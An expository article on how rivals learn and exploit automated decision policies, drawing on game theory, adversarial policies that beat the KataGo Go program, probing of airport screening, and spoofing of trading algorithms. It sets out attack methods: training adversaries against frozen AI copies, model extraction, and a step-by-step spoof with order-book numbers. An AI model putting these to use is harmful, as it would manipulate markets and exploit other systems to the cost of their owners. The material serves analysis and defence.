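# Exploitable predictability of fully automated decision policies

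## What it means for a policy to be predictable and exploitable

A fully automated decision policy is a rule that software carries out with no person deciding or reviewing the individual actions. People write the rule, set its limits and can switch it off. Examples include many trading programs, the repricing tools of online shops, the sensing systems of some vehicles and weapons, and software agents that buy and sell on someone's behalf.

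A fully automated decision policy gives the same response, or the same odds over responses, whenever the same situation recurs. A rival who watches it for long enough, or probes it by acting just to see how it reacts, may learn to predict its next move and set up a situation in which that move is a mistake. One argument against full delegation is therefore that an organisation loses the element of surprise when it hands every decision to software, but keeps some of it if people have a say in individual decisions. This argument conflates several claims. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, provides most of the terms needed to separate them.

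### Policies, best responses and discretion

A policy is a rule that maps what an actor observes to what it does. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy", a usage that goes back to von Neumann's (1928) paper on parlour games, *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. As Kjeldsen (2001) explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, a strategy in this sense is a complete plan that specifies a decision for every situation that could arise. A strategy is pure if it involves no randomness and mixed if it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The best response to a policy is whatever earns the other side the most against it.

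A bank clerk who works from a manual has a policy, just as a program does. The clerk may also have discretion, the power to depart from the rule in a particular case, such as by holding back a transfer that passes every written check but looks wrong. A program that lets the transfer through has no discretion, however elaborate its checks. Adding randomness doesn't give it discretion, because the random departures are part of the rule.

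### Matching pennies

The harm of being predictable is easiest to see in matching pennies, a children's game. The actor covers a coin, and the opponent guesses which side is up. The opponent wins 1 from the actor for a right guess and loses 1 to the actor for a wrong one, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the actor shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who always guesses heads wins 60% of rounds, so the actor loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. An actor who shows each side with probability one half loses nothing on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities, because either guess is right half the time. In *John von Neumann's game-theoretic legacy*, Simonovits (2024) describes the players as randomising "to hide their intentions". Randomising hides only the next move, and the rule that generates it can be public.

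The frequency of each move doesn't by itself determine whether a policy is exploitable. An actor who strictly alternates heads and tails also plays heads half the time, but loses 1 every round to anyone who has spotted the pattern.

Exploitability puts a number on the weakness. For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game,

$$E(\pi) = v - \min_{b} u(\pi, b)$$

Here $u(\pi, b)$ is the actor's average payoff when it follows $\pi$ and the opponent does $b$. The minimum is over all opponent behaviors $b$, and $v$ is the highest average payoff that any policy can guarantee the actor. In matching pennies $v = 0$. The 60% policy averages −0.2 against its best response, so its exploitability is 0.2. An actor that shows heads with probability $p$, independently each round, has $E = |2p - 1|$, which ranges from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for an actor that always shows the same side.

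*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a single strategy this way, as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Other papers give one score for a whole set of players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this equals the average of the two players' $E$ values, so readers comparing published figures need to check which definition each paper uses.

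$E(\pi)$ is also a worst case, and actual losses depend on the opponent. An opponent who guesses at random gains nothing against the 60% actor.

### The minimax theorem

It isn't obvious that $v$ should be worth much. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann began by supposing that the opponent already knew the actor's choice, although the rules of the game forbid this. The actor should then take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In matching pennies without randomising, that outcome is −1, because an opponent who knows which side is up always guesses correctly. If the actor instead heard the opponent's guess before choosing, the actor would get +1. These are the lowest and highest payoffs in the game. Von Neumann closed the gap between them by letting each player set probabilities for the options and then choose by a random draw, like pulling a numbered lot from an urn.

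Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions has a value, $v$. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least $v$ on average whatever the other does, and the other has a mixed strategy that limits the first player's average earnings to at most $v$. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, point out that these guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy. A fully automated actor in such a game could therefore publish its program and be no worse off, provided that it runs the right mixed strategy and that the opponent cannot foresee the random draws.

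The theorem assumes two players with exactly opposed interests and a list of actions that both of them know. It guarantees an average result, and Simonovits adds that the model is relevant only if the game is played many times or by many players. Kjeldsen notes that critics have also called the minimax solution too defensive. The fair-coin player breaks even against an opponent who always guesses heads, although showing tails would win every round. But a player who switches to always showing tails has a one-sided policy with exploitability 1, which works only as long as the opponent doesn't notice. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives this as a reason for measuring exploitability, because tests against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit one opponent's quirks but are very vulnerable to a counter-attack.

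### Predictable and exploitable are different properties

The least predictable policy is not always the least exploitable. It is in matching pennies, but not in another of Karlin and Peres's games. In that game, a hider puts either one gold coin in the left hand or two in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it.

A hider who always puts one coin in the left hand is perfectly predictable and loses 1 a round. If the hider instead chooses with equal probability between that and putting two coins in the right hand, the chooser can pick the right hand every time and still win 1 a round on average. The hider's best policy is to use the left hand with probability 2/3. The chooser then wins 2/3 a round on average from either hand, which is the value of the game. The first two policies each lose 1/3 more than this, so they have the same exploitability of 1/3, even though the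 second is the most random policy available. To minimize exploitability, the hider must randomize with the right probabilities, which depend on the payoffs.

In some games, the actor doesn't need to randomize. In another of their examples, one row of the payoff table gives the actor 2 or 3, depending on the opponent's move, and the other row gives 1 or 0. The actor should play the first row every time. The opponent can predict this with certainty but can only use the prediction to hold the actor to 2, which is the value of the game anyway.

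Most commerce is not zero-sum, so a rival's best response may leave the actor unharmed. Being predictable can even help the actor when it amounts to commitment, which means being bound to a policy in a way the other side can see and rely on. $E(\pi)$ doesn't carry over directly to such settings. A workable substitute is the drop in the actor's earnings once a rival has learned its policy.

### Four ways to be hard to predict

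An actor can be hard to predict because its choices are random, because its rule is secret, because it keeps changing, or because it does something nobody had thought of. These sources of unpredictability fail in different circumstances, so the strengths of one don't support an argument that relies on another.

Randomness is the only defense that still works when the policy is fully disclosed, but it fails if an adversary can predict the random draws. Software commonly computes its "random" numbers with a formula from a starting number called the seed, and anyone who recovers the seed can compute every later choice. *FlyAI* (2024), a paper that proposes feeding a living fly's responses into a program's decisions, asserts that hackers have sometimes done this to AI systems. The paper is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is real.

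A deterministic rule can look random to an opponent who can't see the information it depends on. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that private information of this sort can stand in for deliberate randomization. But acting on private information can reveal it. In an example from Karlin and Peres, a coin toss decides between two payoff tables. Only the first player learns the result, but she has to move first and in full view. If she plays the best row of the true table, her move reveals which table it is, and the second player's reply holds her to 1.5 on average. She can get 2.5 by ignoring what she knows. Karlin and Peres compare this to the position of the Allies in the Second World War, who could read German Enigma traffic but risked revealing that fact each time they acted on it.

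When an actor adapts, its rival's records become outdated because they describe the actor's old policy. Adapting works only while the actor changes faster than the rival learns, and only if the changes don't follow a pattern.

Novelty, finally, means taking an action the opponent has not modelled. The minimax theorem does not cover novelty, because a payoff table lists every action in advance and von Neumann's complete plans provide for every situation. In practice, an opponent prepares only for the moves it has thought of, and its best response to those may be useless or even harmful to it against a different move.

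### A learning rule is also a rule

Automated systems that adjust to results, as many do, can still be predictable, though the adjustment may reassure their owners. A fixed policy always responds to the same situation in the same way. A fixed learning rule changes what the actor does as results come in, but the rule itself stays the same. An opponent who knows the rule and has seen the same results can often work out the actor's next step.

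Suppose an actor in matching pennies always shows the side its opponent has guessed less often so far, or heads when the counts are equal. Its choices keep changing, but an opponent who knows the rule keeps the same count, predicts each choice and wins every round.

Better learning rules exist, and they are usually judged by regret, the difference between what the best single action, played throughout, would have earned and what the learner earned. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero. The best-known such rule, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that have done well and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. This is enough to protect the learner in matching pennies. Over any run of play, either always choosing heads or always choosing tails would have at least broken even, and the learner does nearly as well as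 the better of the two, so its average loss shrinks towards zero.

The protection weakens once interests are only partly opposed. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) studies a no-regret learner facing an opponent, the "optimiser", who knows what kind of learner it is. Let $V$ be what the optimiser could earn per round by settling on one mixed strategy and letting the learner find its best reply. Under mild assumptions about the game, the optimiser can earn very nearly $V$ per round against any no-regret learner. In some games it can earn more than $V$ by varying its play over time against any "mean-based" learner, which favours actions according to their average past results. Many popular learning rules are mean-based, including multiplicative weights. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes this strategy as misleading the learner, because the optimiser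 builds up a history that makes the wrong action look good.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller in an auction can extract the entire gain from trade when the only buyer bids by a mean-based rule. This is more than the seller could get from a strategic buyer. A known defence is to use a learner with "no swap regret", meaning one that could not, in hindsight, have done appreciably better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. The optimiser can get no more than $V$ against such a learner.

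These results mostly make the strong assumption that the optimiser knows the learner's rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) instead gives the optimiser advice about the learner's algorithm, which is closer to the position of a rival who has to infer the rule from outside.

### The argument against full delegation, in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that full delegation gives up a valuable unpredictability comes apart into four premises:

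1. Automated policies are easier to learn than human conduct.
2. Rivals can turn prediction into gain.
3. The automated actor cannot cheaply disguise or repair its policy.
4. Human discretion would supply the missing unpredictability.

The argument works only if all of them hold. They may hold in one field and fail in another, so the argument could be sound for trading, for example, but unsound for air defence.

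Under Premise 1, software is easier to forecast than people doing the same job, so evidence that rivals can learn to forecast software is not enough to establish it. Language models are the obvious candidates for software that is hard to forecast. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines them as military decision-makers, discusses a "predictability problem", the difficulty of anticipating what such systems will do in use even when they function as designed. Whether this counts against the premise depends on who is forecasting, because an owner may fail to foresee a system's rare blunder while a patient rival can forecast its everyday responses quite well.

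A rival may forecast a policy's decisions accurately and still be unable to profit. If the policy is close to a minimax strategy, there is little to win, and probing it may cost more than the rival earns. Finding the best response may also be too hard. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the computation can be difficult in general, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* proves that no efficient method finds the optimiser's best play against a standard learner in every game. Premise 2 is false wherever such obstacles prevent a rival from profiting in practice. A proof of hardness doesn't by itself show that they do, because a rival can make money from a response that is good but not optimal.

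Premise 3 depends on the word "cheaply". It fails if the actor can add some randomness (as guards do when they vary their rounds), keep its rule secret, or retrain often, and the change prevents more losses than it causes. It holds if each of these remedies spoils the performance that made automation attractive, or if rivals relearn the policy as fast as the actor can change it.

*War Elephants* (2024), a paper on combat AI and human oversight, comes close to stating premise 4. It claims that AI "enriched by human intuition and experience" brings an unpredictability that an adversary relying on AI alone might struggle to process in real time. Intuition and experience sound more like sources of novelty than of randomness, and the difference affects what would refute the claim. If the benefit comes from randomness, the premise is false if a random number generator works as well as a person.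 If it comes from novelty, the premise is false where people depart from the rule in ways that rivals can anticipate, or where they intervene too rarely or too late for the surprise to matter. It would also be false if software could produce equally useful unmodelled actions on its own.

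## How an adversary learns an automated policy

Premise 1 is that automated policies are easier to learn than human behaviour. Rivals can watch and probe both people and programs, but with a program they can often also get a copy and practise on it.

### Watching and probing

Watching is cheap and gives the actor no warning, but it is slow when the policy involves chance. Take the player from the first section who shows heads 60% of the time. To estimate that frequency to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, a watcher needs about

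$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

rounds. (The 0.25 is the largest variance a yes/no outcome can have, which is the safe assumption for someone who doesn't yet know the habit.) After 96 rounds, an observed 60% only just rules out a fair coin. Cutting the error to 5 points takes four times as many rounds, about 384.

Probing a deterministic rule can be much faster. Suppose a bank's program holds back any transfer above a secret limit, which is one of about 1,000 possible values. A customer sends a transfer in the middle of the range and sees whether it goes through. The result rules out half the possible limits, and repeating this on the remaining range halves them again each time. Because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten transfers are enough to find the limit, and twenty would be enough for a million possible values.

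The difference between 10 and 96 comes from how noisy the responses are and who chooses the questions, not from whether software or a person is responding. An adversary takes as long to learn a program that randomizes as to learn the coin player, and can learn a clerk's fixed limit in ten transfers if the clerk applies it strictly.

A careful learner may need far more evidence than the simple formula suggests. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a program that watches a fixed opponent in small poker-like games and looks for departures from equilibrium play, which no opponent can exploit. It tracks 30 action frequencies and limits the chance of any false alarm in a match to 5%. It counts a habit only when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the frequency is more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. The 60/40 coin player is exactly 10 points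 from equilibrium, so a program with this rule would almost never confirm the habit, however long it watched.

The hardest opponents for such a learner are those whose departures are small and spread over many decisions. But acting on a half-learned policy is dangerous. In Li and Huang's tests, a method that immediately played the best response to its partial model lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of these opponents.

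An adversary who only watches also cannot see how the actor would behave in situations that don't arise. *StratFormer* (2026), a system for modelling and exploiting opponents in games with hidden information, addresses this with some probing. In its first training phase, it plays an equilibrium policy while learning to model its opponents, but 15% of the time it makes a random legal move, so that it also sees replies to moves that equilibrium play would avoid. In the second phase, it learns to exploit them, with full best responses against the weakest opponents and more cautious play against those near equilibrium.

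An adversary can learn from probes even when the replies lack detail. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) describes a method that uses only a face detector's yes-or-no answers to construct images that mislead it.

### What makes software easy or hard to probe

Most programs give the same answer to the same input, so what an adversary learns from one probe holds until the next update. A program also doesn't detect odd patterns of use unless someone has written a check for them, whereas a clerk who receives ten transfers that get closer and closer to the limit may ask why. Organisations often run identical copies of a program in many places, so an adversary can spread its probes across them or use what it learns from one copy on another. Two Norwegian day traders used small trades to learn how the pricing program of the trading firm Timber Hill would respond.

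Noise makes probing slower. If the bank's program gave the wrong answer at random a fifth of the time, a customer could repeat each test transfer 15 times and go with the majority answer. This would find the limit about 96% of the time but take 150 transfers instead of ten, though cleverer search methods need fewer. Many inputs slow probing further. If the limit also depended on 20 yes/no facts about the customer and the payment, there could be over a million different limits to find. But real rules are rarely that intricate, and a thief needs to know only the limit that applies to the planned theft.

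Updates to the policy and the cost of probing it both slow an adversary down. Probing a trading program, for example, requires making real trades with real money. The owner can also record who probes the policy and what they try.

A large number of inputs is less of an obstacle when a rival can train a program against an unchanging copy of the policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by freezing it at various stages of its training and training other programs to beat each frozen version. An opponent that never changes is in effect part of the environment, so the challenger is the only one learning, and a small neural network can handle the task. The longer Solly had trained, the more trouble these challengers had exploiting it, even though the later versions were just as fixed as the early ones.

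*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a fixed policy that had learned by playing with copies of itself and relied on other agents moving around it clockwise. The policy earned a reward of 240 with its copies, but only 4.6 with an adversary that had discovered this weakness.

### Trial runs at the airport

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS), which compared travellers' records with a secret profile and flagged the highest scorers for extra checks. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that keeping the profile secret gave little protection, because travellers can tell whether they have been flagged by whether staff unpack their bags. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless trips, then assign the attack to someone who had repeatedly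 passed without a flag.

Their calculation supposes that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They assume that a thorough search stops an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If the airport picks the whole 8% at random, it stops

$$0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.25 = 29\%$$

of attackers. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker whom the profile is certain to miss faces only the random searches, and the airport stops

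$$0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.25 = 26\%.$$

The profile does better than random selection as long as it flags more than 6% of actual attackers, and probing can push the figure below that. In simulations that assumed a range of profile accuracies, CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, and at six trips the profile was useless.

Random selection resists this because the outcome of one trip doesn't help predict the next. A traveller who has passed ten times still has an 8% chance of a thorough search on the eleventh. However, the draw has to happen late enough that travellers can't learn the result in advance. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a warning that US boarding passes carried the outcome in their bar codes, where passengers could read it, and suggests that rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint would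 be enough.

The three-point gap depends on guessed detection rates. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, point out that the argument also assumes that the group has an unlimited supply of recruits, that each recruit's risk rating is independent of the others', and that the ratings stay constant between trial and attack. It also leaves out the possibility that a trial deters the attackers.

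They give the example of a lone attacker who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The system has a 60% chance of sending him to a thorough search, where he would succeed 15% of the time. Otherwise he would succeed 80% of the time. If he doesn't probe, his overall chance is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%, so he attacks. If he probes first, he gives up whenever the system sends him to a thorough search, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. This is a reason to doubt that an adversary's learning a policy always hurts the actor who runs it, but it is no objection to premise 1, because he still learned what he wanted to know from the probe.

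### Training against a frozen program

The most thorough demonstration of learning from a copy comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read its output, but could not see its weights, the network's internal numbers. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. They kept KataGo frozen, so it did not learn from the games.

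KataGo had become strong by playing against itself. The researchers instead had their adversary play against KataGo, and trained it only on the adversary's own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched further before each move.

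The first adversary trained this way won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers wrote a rule to prevent such passes, and the adversary lost every one of 1,000 games. They then ran the same training against the patched program and got a second adversary, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

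This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much the program searches before each move. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

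Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before a learner with a private copy found them. This is strong evidence that software is learnable, but only for a rival who can practise against a private copy.

### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary's results got steadily worse, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against the updated program at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against updated versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

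Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more systematically. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-written ring positions. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they tested whether the network's design had caused the flaw by replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained attackers defeated all three defenses.

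| Defense | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
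| Nine alternating rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. The ring attacks were variations on the old one that look only slightly different to human players. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these tests for general readers, KataGo's developer suggested why the variations work. Rings seldom occur when the program plays itself, and they vary enormously, for example in their size and in whether the stones inside them are safe. Training on a few kinds of ring doesn't carry over well to the rest, so an attacker needs to find only one kind that the program still handles badly.

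The defenses gave some protection. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, but its win rate dropped to 4% when that program searched with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In their alternating rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to block them. However, the last attacker used only 26% as much computing in total as the defended program, so a determined rival could feasibly train a new attack after each repair.

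### Extracted copies and attacks that transfer

KataGo is free to download, but most companies don't give rivals their programs. A rival may still be able to build a substitute by model extraction, in which the rival sends the target many inputs, records the outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. The substitute can work quite differently inside, as long as it responds similarly in the situations that matter. The owner might notice the queries used to build the substitute, but can't see the rival practicing against it afterward.

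An adversary may be able to learn how a physical machine behaves just by buying one and testing it. According to UC San Diego, researchers bought a government-surplus Secure 1000, a body scanner formerly used at airports, on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. Although the official evaluations were secret, the researchers found blind spots that changes in screening procedure could reduce but not eliminate.

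Knowledge gained from a substitute is useful only if it transfers to the original. It often does, because systems trained on similar data by similar methods tend to make similar mistakes. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict every opponent's moves. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

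People were much more successful at using the attack against other systems. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people used the attack against several more programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open system and use it against a closed one.

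An attack that works on one version of a program may fail on another. As the first adversary continued training against the newest KataGo, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to around 22%. An update can therefore spoil a narrowly tuned attack even if no one has identified the flaw. Updates are less likely to help against a flaw that comes from how a whole family of programs learns. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the ring weakness, since the program with the new network design had it too.

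### People have habits too

Adversaries can also learn how people make decisions. Guards walk the same rounds, and people who try to behave randomly tend to leave patterns. Li and Huang note that the small, spread-out departures from equilibrium in their tests also arise naturally in human play. A bureaucracy that applies its manual to the letter is exposed in much the same way as software, because every office gives the same answer to the same question. Probing also predates software. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers rode their target flights in the preceding weeks to make sure they raised no suspicion, which was partly a test of how alert the staff were.

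A human screener, however, may react to something absent from a trial run. In December 1999 a customs officer, Diana Dean, questioned Ahmed Ressam as he drove off a ferry into the United States. His false papers had already passed a check, but he seemed nervous, so she ordered a search, and officers found explosives in the trunk. If he had rehearsed the crossing with an empty trunk, he might have been calm and learned nothing useful about how she would respond. Chakrabarti and Strauss present this case as a success for trained staff, but one case can't show how often officers miss such signs or stop innocent people who are nervous.

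The Go experiments don't settle the comparison either. Amateurs beat the ring adversary, but it had trained against KataGo and modeled its human opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of those opponents would not have helped it much. Nobody could run the equivalent attack on a person, because that person's way of playing would have to stay fixed while the adversary sampled their responses over an enormous number of games.

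Access therefore explains better than regularity why software is often easier to learn. Premise 1 is well supported where a rival can query an unchanging program unobserved and with few resources, or can run a close copy of it. It is much weaker where each probe takes many resources or the owner updates the program often. If a rival can only watch, a program that randomizes properly may be harder to learn than a person.

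## Spoofing: false orders aimed at trading algorithms

Premise 2 is that rivals can gain from prediction. Trading is a good place to test it, because a rival who gets a program to buy at a bad moment can be the seller. The best-studied method is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand.

### What traders infer from the order book

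Most exchanges run an order book, a public list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A limit order specifies a price and waits in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The best bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, usually one cent for US shares. Orders at the same price trade in order of age, oldest first.

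A seller can therefore take the best bid now or post a limit order at a higher price and risk a wait. The length of the wait depends partly on the book's imbalance,

$$\rho = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a}$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the numbers of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, call the book buy-heavy when $\rho$ is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. In their Nasdaq data for October 2017, market orders to buy Intel shares arrived 0.27 times a second when the book was buy-heavy, but only 0.047 times a second when it was sell-heavy. They explain that some traders expect a buy-heavy book to push the price up, so they buy before it does.

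The pattern didn't hold for Amazon, Baidu and Google, where market orders to buy arrived slightly more often when the book was sell-heavy. But García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, found the expected pattern in all six Nasdaq stocks he examined for April 2023, including Amazon. Amazon's 20-for-1 share split in 2022 may be one reason for the change. It made a one-cent tick much larger relative to the price, and imbalance tends to be a better predictor in stocks whose spread is only a tick or so wide.

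García Arenas also estimated how quickly a limit order trades. A sell order at Apple's best ask had a 10.5% chance of trading within one second when the book was sell-heavy and a 19.1% chance when it was buy-heavy. For Cisco, the chance rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. A seller who could convince other traders that the book was buy-heavy would therefore sell much sooner. García Arenas cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that the imbalance between buy and sell orders is one of the key ones.

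### A spoof, step by step

Suppose a trader wants to sell 300 shares. The best bid is $10.00, with buyers for 400 shares, and the best ask is $10.02, with sellers offering 300. She could sell at once for $3,000, but she spoofs instead.

| Step | Shares at best bid | Shares at best ask | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at the start | 400 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.02 | 0.14 |
| She posts a genuine order to sell 300 at $10.01 | 400 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.01 | 0.14 |
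| She posts false orders to buy 2,300 at $10.00 | 2,700 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.01 | 0.80 |
| Algorithms expect a rise and buy her 300 shares | 2,700 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.02 | 0.80 |
| She cancels the false orders | 400 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.02 | 0.14 |

She receives $3,003, and the book ends as it began. If the algorithms sell the shares back at the best bid, they lose the $3 she gained. The sum is tiny, but software can repeat the sequence thousands of times.

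A spoofer can also place false orders on both sides of the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The trader first placed large sell orders, which drove the price down until the trader's own genuine buy order traded. The trader then replaced the sell orders with large buy orders, which pushed the price up so that the trader could sell at a profit. The sequence took 0.6 seconds.

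The main risk for the spoofer is that someone trades with the false orders. In the invented example, the false orders are queued behind genuine orders for 400 shares at the same price. If another trader sold 1,000 shares at the best bid, the spoofer would have to buy 600. Placing the false orders at a lower price reduces this risk but also makes them less likely to mislead trading algorithms.

A spoofer needs to know only the average reaction to a lopsided order book, which she can estimate from public data. Unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, she doesn't need a copy of anyone's program, or even to know which programs are active.

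### Does it still pay to read the book?

If others can place false orders, traders might do better to ignore the order book. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (not the team that attacked KataGo) tested this in a simulated market for a single security. Each trader received noisy estimates of its underlying value and had private reasons to want more or less of it. Some traders set their prices without learning from the order book. Others also looked at which recent orders had traded, estimated the chance that an order at each price would trade, and chose the price with the highest expected gain.

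The researchers ran markets with 28 and 65 traders under nine combinations of price volatility and noise. For each, they looked for approximate equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another of the 11 available policies. Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the order book in all but two of these markets. Both were small markets in which the underlying value changed a lot and traders had fairly good information of their own.

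Next, the researchers added a spoofer that kept a false order for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The order was huge, because everyone else traded one unit at a time and each side of the book averaged only 12 units in the smaller markets and 30 in the larger ones. The spoofer could also always cancel the order before anyone reached it, which is an unrealistic advantage.

Prices rose in every market that had book-readers, and they rose more in the smaller markets. On average, the book-readers together lost 184 units of surplus (gains from trade) in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. The traders who ignored the book gained 19 and 40 units, respectively, from the book-readers' mistakes. The net loss was about 0.9% of the greatest possible surplus in the smaller markets and 0.5% in the larger ones.

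The spoofer also gained little from spoofing. In a separate test, a trader bought one unit cheaply and later sold it. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones. A spoofer that traded more than one unit might earn much more.

When the researchers let traders choose their policies again with the spoofer present, fewer learned from the book, but some still did in most markets. Total gains from trade also remained higher in markets with these traders than in markets without them. A policy can be exploitable and still be the best one available, because the information it uses is worth more than the spoofer takes. This supports premise 3, that the actor cannot cheaply repair its policy, at least for the simplest repair, which is to ignore the book. Doing so protects a trader from false orders but also discards the information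 in genuine ones. The simulation offered traders only 11 policies, so it can't rule out a better repair.

### How much can a spoofer earn?

Cartea and colleagues calculated the best plan for an investor who wants to sell 30 Intel shares within five minutes. The investor can spoof, but each second of spoofing adds to the expected fine. They used the 2017 Nasdaq data to estimate how the market responds to imbalance, then simulated the plan 10,000 times.

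| Expected fine per second | Shares sold by limit order | Shares sold by market order | Shares bought through false orders | Extra revenue, before fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |

When the expected fine is 4 cents a second, the investor does not spoof, because five minutes of spoofing would bring $12 in expected fines, about as much as it would earn. With no fine, spoofing lets the investor sell more shares by limit order, which gets a better price than selling at the best bid. The price also drifts upward while the order book looks buy-heavy. Even the false orders that trade by accident help on average, because the investor can usually resell those shares at a profit.

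The extra $12.13 comes to about 40 cents a share, or 40 times the one-cent spread. That is far too much to expect in a real market. The calculation assumes that other traders treat the false orders as genuine for the full five minutes, even as the promised buying fails to appear. The paper describes the case with no fine as extreme.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured a much smaller effect in ABIDES, a simulator in which prices move only through the actions of about 1,100 artificial traders. The researchers repeatedly placed orders one tick from the best price and cancelled them. Orders equal to the usual number of shares at the best price moved the midpoint between the best bid and best ask by just under 5% of the spread after one second and by about a quarter of the spread after five. Orders six times as large had about the same effect. Orders placed five ticks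 away barely moved the price in the first second. Some of the movement may have come from the displayed orders absorbing incoming trades, which would have happened even if no trader had read the order book.

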